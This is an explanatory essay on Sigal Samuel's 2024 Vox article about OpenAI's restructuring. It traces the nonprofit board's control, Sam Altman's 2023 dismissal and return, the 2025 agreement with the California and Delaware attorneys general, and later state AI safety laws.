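# Sigal Samuel's "OpenAI as we knew it is dead" and what became of OpenAI's nonprofit control

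## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the board that tried to use it, 2015 to mid-2024

"OpenAI as we knew it is dead" is an article by the journalist Sigal Samuel, published in Vox's Future Perfect section in September 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was then reportedly planning to end its nonprofit board's control over the business, and Samuel argued that this would end OpenAI as a project that put safety first. OpenAI later dropped part of the plan. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit still controls it, on terms negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The dispute goes back to the nonprofit's purpose, its board's powers, and what happened when the board used those powers against the chief executive.

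### A charity and its board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) as a Delaware charity in December 2015. Directors of an ordinary company owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, to its shareholders. A charity has no owners, and its directors owe these duties to its charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that typically only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce a charity director's duties. Members of the public generally cannot sue, even though the charity exists for their benefit.

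OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity registry, barred the nonprofit from operating for anyone's private gain. If the nonprofit closed, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to government. Under the bylaws in the same filing, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, so only they could elect or remove directors. The board could dismiss any officer "with or without cause", subject to the officer's employment contract. OpenAI later amended these bylaws, but the board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive.

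The founders chose a nonprofit largely because they did not want a commercial company to control the technology. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In a May 2015 email, Altman wrote that someone other than Google should develop the technology first. He proposed that it belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", with start-up-style pay for the staff if it worked. The email appears in an open letter by Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, academics, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees that opposed the later restructuring. OpenAI (2025) gave California's attorney general a similar explanation, saying that the founders wanted to develop the technology for humanity as a whole and chose a charity to gather private money under strong public commitments.

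In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" and to share any patents with the world. In the copy Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI hoped to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's page now reads only "as possible".

OpenAI's nonprofit status also helped it hire. Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 *New Yorker* article, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

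### The Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published a one-page Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

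Two sentences in the Charter matter most for the later dispute. The first is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Legally, the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's purpose, and this sentence specified whom that purpose was meant to serve. In the second, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, because it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside party to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious.

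As OpenAI was closing its first investment deal with Microsoft in 2019, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, made preserving this clause his top safety demand, and Altman agreed. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman told the reporters he did not remember the exchange that followed. Amodei left in 2020 to found Anthropic, now a chief rival of OpenAI, so this is a competitor's recollection, though he kept notes at the time.

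### The capped-profit company

In 2015 OpenAI's founders announced that backers had pledged $1 billion, but Not for Private Gain puts actual donations at $130.5 million. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and it wanted to bring in investors without giving them control.

OpenAI's solution, announced in March 2019, was a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Most of the staff moved into it. Investors and employees became limited partners with a claim on future profits, while the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Everyone who invested or took equity signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and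 those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The cap limited each investor's total return to a fixed multiple of the amount invested, and the nonprofit received anything above that. For first-round investors, the multiple was 100. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap would apply only after $1 billion in returns. If that stake returned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

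So the cap would yield nothing for the public if OpenAI became merely a very successful company. It was meant for a case where AGI produced wealth on a scale no company had seen. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Otherwise, the nonprofit's stake was small. *The New Yorker* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a director at the time, objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the period, Karnofsky voted against the structure, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees also remember him abstaining. By 2023 the nonprofit had only about 2 percent in ordinary equity, in addition to its right to everything above the caps, according to press reports cited in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

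The profit cap was also less fixed than its name suggests. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected the caps to be lower in later rounds. In 2023 *The Economist* reported, in *Non-profit motives*, a rule change that would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in under four years and exceed six times its starting level in ten. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected public information on the subject.

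OpenAI kept AGI out of its deal with investors. Microsoft's 2019 investment made it OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI, as Fortune (2019) reported, and Brockman said OpenAI could refuse any licence that was contrary to the mission. The nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's licences would then end, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". On paper, a handful of directors with no shares could therefore cut off the largest investor from what might be the company's most valuable technology.

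A public benefit corporation (PBC) offers the public much less protection than OpenAI's capped-profit company, whose investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before profit. In Delaware, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that courts give directors wide latitude. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business was to become one under the plan of September 2024.

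### November 2023

By late 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They were only half the board and could not act without one of the insiders, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined them.

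On 17 November the four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. The statement contained no examples. Brockman lost his post as chairman and quit.

The decision lasted four days. Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI earlier that year, announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounts. OpenAI's employees threatened to resign en masse and follow them. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, pressed for Altman's return. Emmett Shear, who replaced her two days later, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* in the newsletter *The Batch*. On 21 November the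 board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

The board still had its legal authority, but it gave way because the employees it needed were ready to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large share in a company's future profits, who can push it toward profit even where shareholders have little formal power. The 2019 structure carefully restricted investors' votes, but it also gave employees equity without any clause requiring them to stay.

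Money wasn't the only reason employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, saw the board's decision as a threat to the mission. She testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

### Why the directors did it

The former directors say they could no longer believe what Altman told them. In May 2024 Toner said in a podcast interview that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Toner said Altman also gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working. That complaint concerns the board's central purpose.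 The ChatGPT example is probably weaker, since the underlying model had been available to developers for months and staff considered the launch a minor research preview.

More of this came out under oath in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission. Toner testified that Sutskever had first come to her with serious concerns, and that a "pattern of behavior" led to the dismissal rather than any single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes. McCauley said the nonprofit structure had depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a deposition that The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

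Murati's testimony may carry more weight, since she had wanted Altman to return in 2023 (she has since founded her own AI start-up). According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she was concerned that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer put the accusations of Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley to Altman, he said he did not agree with them.

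The other account comes from WilmerHale, a law firm that a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith, O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press.

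Both accounts say the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, and WilmerHale accepted that the public statement of 17 November gave the board's real reasons. They differ on whether lost trust is itself a safety matter. WilmerHale treated it as separate from safety, while Toner and McCauley thought the two were inseparable because a part-time board knows about safety mostly what the chief executive chooses to tell it. Schizer, the nonprofit-law expert whom Musk's lawyers hired for the trial, took a similar view. He held that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled others about it, as Musk's side alleged, the board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe.

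The published summary does not establish whether Altman misled the board. OpenAI released no full report, and many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

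After the review was complete, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, head of the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Campbell testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

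### The departures of May 2024

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI had created it less than a year earlier to work out how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The company had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the promise. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between one and two percent. When Leike complained, Murati replied that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

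Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that month that the loss of senior safety staff and Altman's return to the board "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance". They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern itself* (2024) reported that they now thought self-governance could not reliably withstand the profit motive and were asking governments to regulate.

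## What the article argued in September 2024

### The Reuters report

On 25 September 2024 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control (Hu and Cai, 2024, *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*). The sources said that the nonprofit would continue to exist and hold a minority stake, Altman would receive equity for the first time, and OpenAI would try to remove the cap on investors' returns. They said the business could be worth $150 billion after the change.

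Reuters' sources said that OpenAI was still working out the plan with lawyers and shareholders, and that the timeline was uncertain. Hu and Cai noted that any change also needed the approval of the nonprofit's nine-member board. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not say whether it would keep control. Reuters' sources had also said it would continue to exist.

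OpenAI's staff already knew that some change was likely. Twelve days earlier, Hays (2024) had reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* that Altman expected it in 2025. The Reuters report added that the nonprofit would lose control, Altman would receive equity and the caps would end.

Mira Murati, the technology chief who had briefly replaced Altman in November 2023, announced her resignation the same day. Bob McGrew, the research chief, and Barret Zoph, a research vice president, followed within hours. Altman said the next day that the departures had nothing to do with the restructuring, according to NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. Samuel doubted the timing was a coincidence, but neither she nor Reuters had evidence of a link.

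### Samuel's argument

Samuel's Vox article appeared within two days of the Reuters report. It begins with OpenAI's founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Samuel wrote that this was now false. Jeffrey Wu, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on its early language models, told her that people could say goodbye to the original OpenAI that wanted to be free of financial obligations. His remark showed that the sense of loss extended to people who had built the company's technology, though he had no new facts about the plan.

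Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Samuel that the restructuring would formalise a pursuit of profit that outsiders had known about for some time. This supports Samuel's view of where OpenAI was heading but fits less well with her headline, because if Kreps was right, the OpenAI that Samuel was mourning had ended before September 2024.

Samuel held Altman responsible. The board had dismissed him in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and she argued that he had now stripped it of control. He would also get equity worth billions, though he had cited his lack of equity, including before Congress, as a reason to trust him. He had said he took none because most board members had to have no financial stake. In a passage that the newsletter Transformer quoted that week, Samuel wrote that Altman had spent years assuring the press, the public and Congress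 that OpenAI cared more about safety than money, and was now "not even bothering to play games anymore".

Samuel also argued that lifting the caps on returns would give investors money that OpenAI had promised to the public, because returns above the caps were to go to the nonprofit.

Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee, gave Samuel the most careful version of this point. He said that removing the caps from existing investments would in effect move billions from the nonprofit to investors, which would be a money grab unless the nonprofit were appropriately compensated.

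Samuel concluded that the public could not rely on rules a company makes for itself. OpenAI had built an unusual legal structure to protect its mission from the profit motive, and its leaders were preparing to dismantle that structure. She wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead. Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, had come to the same view in May.

### How well the argument stood that week

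Samuel wrote as though OpenAI had already carried out the plan, but the board had only decided to consider a restructuring. A person with knowledge of the matter told CNBC that nobody had finalised a plan, and even Transformer, which was critical of OpenAI that week, called the changes "rumoured". The nonprofit board's control of the company had not changed when the article appeared, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that this control would stay, as Fortune (2025) reported.

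But OpenAI's reply did not address her main charge, because a nonprofit can continue to exist, and even grow rich, without controlling the business it used to run. With a minority stake and no control, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could have given money away but could not have dismissed the chief executive or held back a dangerous model. Samuel read the proposal correctly on this point, but she was wrong to treat it as settled.

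The problem with the claim about the founding promise is that the sentence Samuel quoted had stopped being true in 2019. OpenAI accepted a need to generate financial returns that year, when it created the capped-profit company and took Microsoft's money. The 2024 plan would still have made a real change by removing limits on those returns.

Samuel's claims about the board are also in some tension. If Altman had already beaten the board in November 2023, its formal control was worth little, and the public would lose little if the board gave it up. But if that control was still worth a great deal, the board could use it to reject the plan. Samuel could fairly answer that legal powers outlast the people who hold them, which is probably the best case for her alarm. A stronger board can follow a weak one, and an attorney general can hold directors to a charity's purpose only while the charity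 has something to protect.

Kelsey Piper, who also wrote for Future Perfect, examined the plan more patiently in October. For *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, she asked experts in nonprofit law how a charity can become an ordinary company. They told her that it can't. A charity may sell what it owns, but only at a fair market price, and it must then spend the proceeds on its charitable purpose. For example, a charity that owns land can sell it to pay for its work, but can't sell it cheaply to a director's nephew.

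On this view, OpenAI's nonprofit was negotiating a sale. It owned some of OpenAI's intellectual property, controlled the business, and had the right to all returns above the caps. OpenAI did not have enough cash to buy all of this, so it would pay in shares. Piper cited Mastercard as a precedent. Mastercard began as a nonprofit collaboration among banks, and when it became a public company, it founded a charity that was worth $47 billion by the time she wrote.

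Setting a fair price was the hard part. The Information had reported that the nonprofit would probably get at least 25 percent of the new company, worth at least $37 billion on paper. Many of the experts Piper spoke to thought this was much too low. Control of a company often adds about 40 percent to the value of its shares, and the returns above the caps could be enormous if OpenAI built AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with a majority of the shares, or at least $80 billion.

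Piper considered it "far too soon" to accuse OpenAI of a bait and switch. She would make that accusation if the nonprofit received a quarter of the company when careful estimates gave it most of the value. She was not confident that the nonprofit would get more. Her sources described directors who were friendly to Altman, and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, warned that with sums like $150 billion, "the law has a way of getting weak".

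Piper's account is the better guide to what the nonprofit would be paid, because it leaves open whether Hilton's condition would be met. Samuel quoted the condition but wrote as if it had already failed, when nobody outside the negotiations knew how much the nonprofit would get. Reuters mentioned a minority stake, which suggested that the nonprofit would get at least something.

But a fair price would not have met Samuel's concern about safety. A foundation with $80 billion could pay for a lot of research into AI risks, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Piper argued that the board had never really been able to do this either. Its control had proved in November 2023 to be "power on paper and none in practice", so a rich foundation might well do more good. The two writers disagree about whether a legal power that failed once is worth keeping. One failure, under a board that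 explained itself badly and faced a mass resignation, seems weak evidence that it would always fail.

Piper made one of Samuel's mistakes too. She wrote that the nonprofit was "definitely" going to give up control, seven months before OpenAI said it would not.

Vox's owner, Vox Media, had a business relationship with OpenAI throughout this period. Piper's article disclosed that Vox Media was one of several publishers with partnership agreements with the company, and said that its reporting remained editorially independent. Neither Piper's article nor Samuel's seems to favour OpenAI.

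### Altman's equity

The claim that Altman would get equity worth billions went further than the reporting behind it. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering giving him a 7 percent stake, which would have been worth about $10 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). At a staff meeting on 26 September, Altman said talk of a "giant equity stake" was "just not true" and that there were "no current plans" for him to receive equity.

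Altman's denial did not rule out a smaller or later stake. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, confirmed that the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but said they had not discussed figures or made any decisions. Samuel was therefore right that equity was under discussion, but she mistakenly presented it as agreed.

Altman and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told the same meeting that investors were worried about his lack of equity. Investors usually want a chief executive to lose money when they do. But Samuel thought a chief executive with no shares had one less reason to put profit before safety.

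Two years later Altman still had no direct stake in OpenAI. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he said his only exposure was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, Dina (2026) reports that Altman called his decision not to take equity a mistake and wished he had just taken the stock. He said that most people don't think about the world that way, and that having no equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing".

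This prediction failed. It was also less important to Samuel's case than the sum of money made it seem, because she objected to Altman's power over OpenAI as well as his possible wealth. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true" and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

### Regulation

When Samuel called for regulation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had yet to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill the legislature had passed in late August. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some costly modified versions of them.

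The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to have several safeguards in place before they began training such a model, including protection against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

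OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's opposition somewhat supports Samuel's charge that its enthusiasm for regulation was insincere, though a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, days after Samuel's article appeared. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that there must be enforceable consequences for bad actors, so he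 was not defending self-regulation.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Goodwin, 2025). The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, but it does single out developers by the computing power behind their models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom therefore accepted a version of the approach he had criticised in 2024.

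New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as sharing a core template, with similar definitions and thresholds. Illinois went further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. That requirement starts in 2028, and fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins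 (2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly audits two years earlier.

The Illinois law covers OpenAI, as the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* notes. This time OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework without federal action. Lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported.

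Samuel therefore got a good part of the regulation she asked for, though in a weaker form than the bill on Newsom's desk when she wrote. None of these laws deals with who controls an AI company or who receives its profits. Developers still write their own safety frameworks, but they now have to publish them, and from 2028 an outsider will check whether the developers follow them.

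## How the plan changed and what was agreed, October 2024 to October 2025

### The December 2024 proposal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plan on 9 October 2024, two weeks after the Reuters report. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

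OpenAI (2024) published its own version of the plan on 27 December. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Independent financial advisers would decide how many shares the nonprofit should get for its existing interest.

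OpenAI's main reason was that it needed more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said that investors providing such sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business.

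These reasons support ordinary shares better than they support ending the nonprofit's control. Many investors own ordinary shares in companies that somebody else controls. The board's inability to weigh investors' interests was an intended effect of the structure OpenAI designed in 2019.

The PBC would have taken OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit, but its directors would only have had to balance the mission against other interests. Fortune (2024) also expected a change to the special terms that kept AGI out of investors' hands. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags". He asked how OpenAI would divide the voting rights, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would make it easier for the PBC to become a normal company.

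### The reversal

The first sign of a change came in February 2025, when OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025). That motive had little to do with safety. The voting rights would also have let OpenAI answer critics of the December plan.

In *An Open Letter* in April, the Not for Private Gain coalition asked the two attorneys general to intervene. It argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only a means to this. On this view, control over how AGI is developed and governed was part of what the charity held for the public, and the directors would breach their duty if they gave it up, whatever the price. This went further than the arguments of the experts Kelsey Piper had interviewed,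 who mostly asked whether the nonprofit would get enough money.

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice more bluntly credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both accounts give the attorneys general a role, so pressure from them is the best-supported explanation. The open letter may also have helped, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Musk's interest in taking over the company gave the board a separate reason to keep control.

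OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He reasoned that no single company would then collect the enormous windfall the caps were meant to capture. This is a fair point about how likely the windfall is, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should drop a rule that would cost investors nothing unless the windfall came.

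Investors accepted the new plan. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", and Taylor called it "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, kept to its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to Altman, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). OpenAI evidently did not need to end the nonprofit's control to raise this money, though it may have needed to end the caps.

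The Not for Private Gain coalition was only partly satisfied. In its follow-up letter of 12 May, it pointed out that a PBC's directors do not by default have to put a charitable mission first, whereas the capped-profit company's operating agreement had required this. So a nonprofit could control a board whose members were legally free to compromise on the mission. The attorneys general spent much of the next five months on this problem.

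### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office signed an agreement with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The terms below come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are largely the same.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares called Class N stock. These give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The nonprofit keeps these rights as long as it holds the stock, and only its board can decide to give the stock up.

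On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This departs sharply from the balancing that Delaware law normally requires of a PBC, and it largely answers the coalition's objection in that area. On other matters, such as pricing, lobbying or how fast to expand, the directors can still balance the mission against profit. Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule did not cover lobbying.

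The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even when the model falls within the risk thresholds OpenAI has set for itself. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The exact scope of the committee's powers is harder to judge because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when the coalition assessed the deal.

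The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal, and the nonprofit pays reasonable costs. The notice period gives the state time to prepare a challenge, but not the power to veto the proposal. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum.

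The PBC must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The Not for Private Gain coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission. The table compares the three arrangements, largely following the coalition's analysis.

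| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; they balance the mission against other interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Who can remove those directors | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders | The nonprofit's board or, within limits, two-thirds of shareholders |
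| Who can halt a model's release | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, or the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |
| What the nonprofit owns | About 2 percent, plus all returns above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 percent, then about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit lost day-to-day management of the business. Its board could previously overrule any decision, including those on prices or products. It can now veto certain transactions and safety decisions, but otherwise has to work through the directors it appoints.

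The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Microsoft's licences once excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have kept such a system off the market if that was best for humanity. Microsoft's rights now extend to AGI. The safety committee could still block an AGI system it considered dangerous, but the nonprofit has no separate right to decide that a safe one should not become a commercial product. This is probably the concession furthest from what OpenAI's founders said they wanted.

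The third loss is the nonprofit's exclusive power to remove directors. This is easy to miss in the memorandum, which gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. According to Not for Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders could use this power to remove a director who seemed too devoted to the mission.

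In practice they would struggle to do so. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the PBC, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit voted against a removal, Microsoft and the holders of about 84 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. Even if the removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. But removals will become easier if new share issues shrink the nonprofit's stake.

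### Dismissing the chief executive

In November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman with a single vote. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted after the May reversal that a future board could, in theory, do the same. Removing the chief executive would now take more steps, because he runs the PBC, which has its own board.

That board also faces a higher threshold for dismissal. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to vote for it, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), a newsletter item based on documents from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The analysis came from Schizer, Musk's expert witness, so it deserves some caution.

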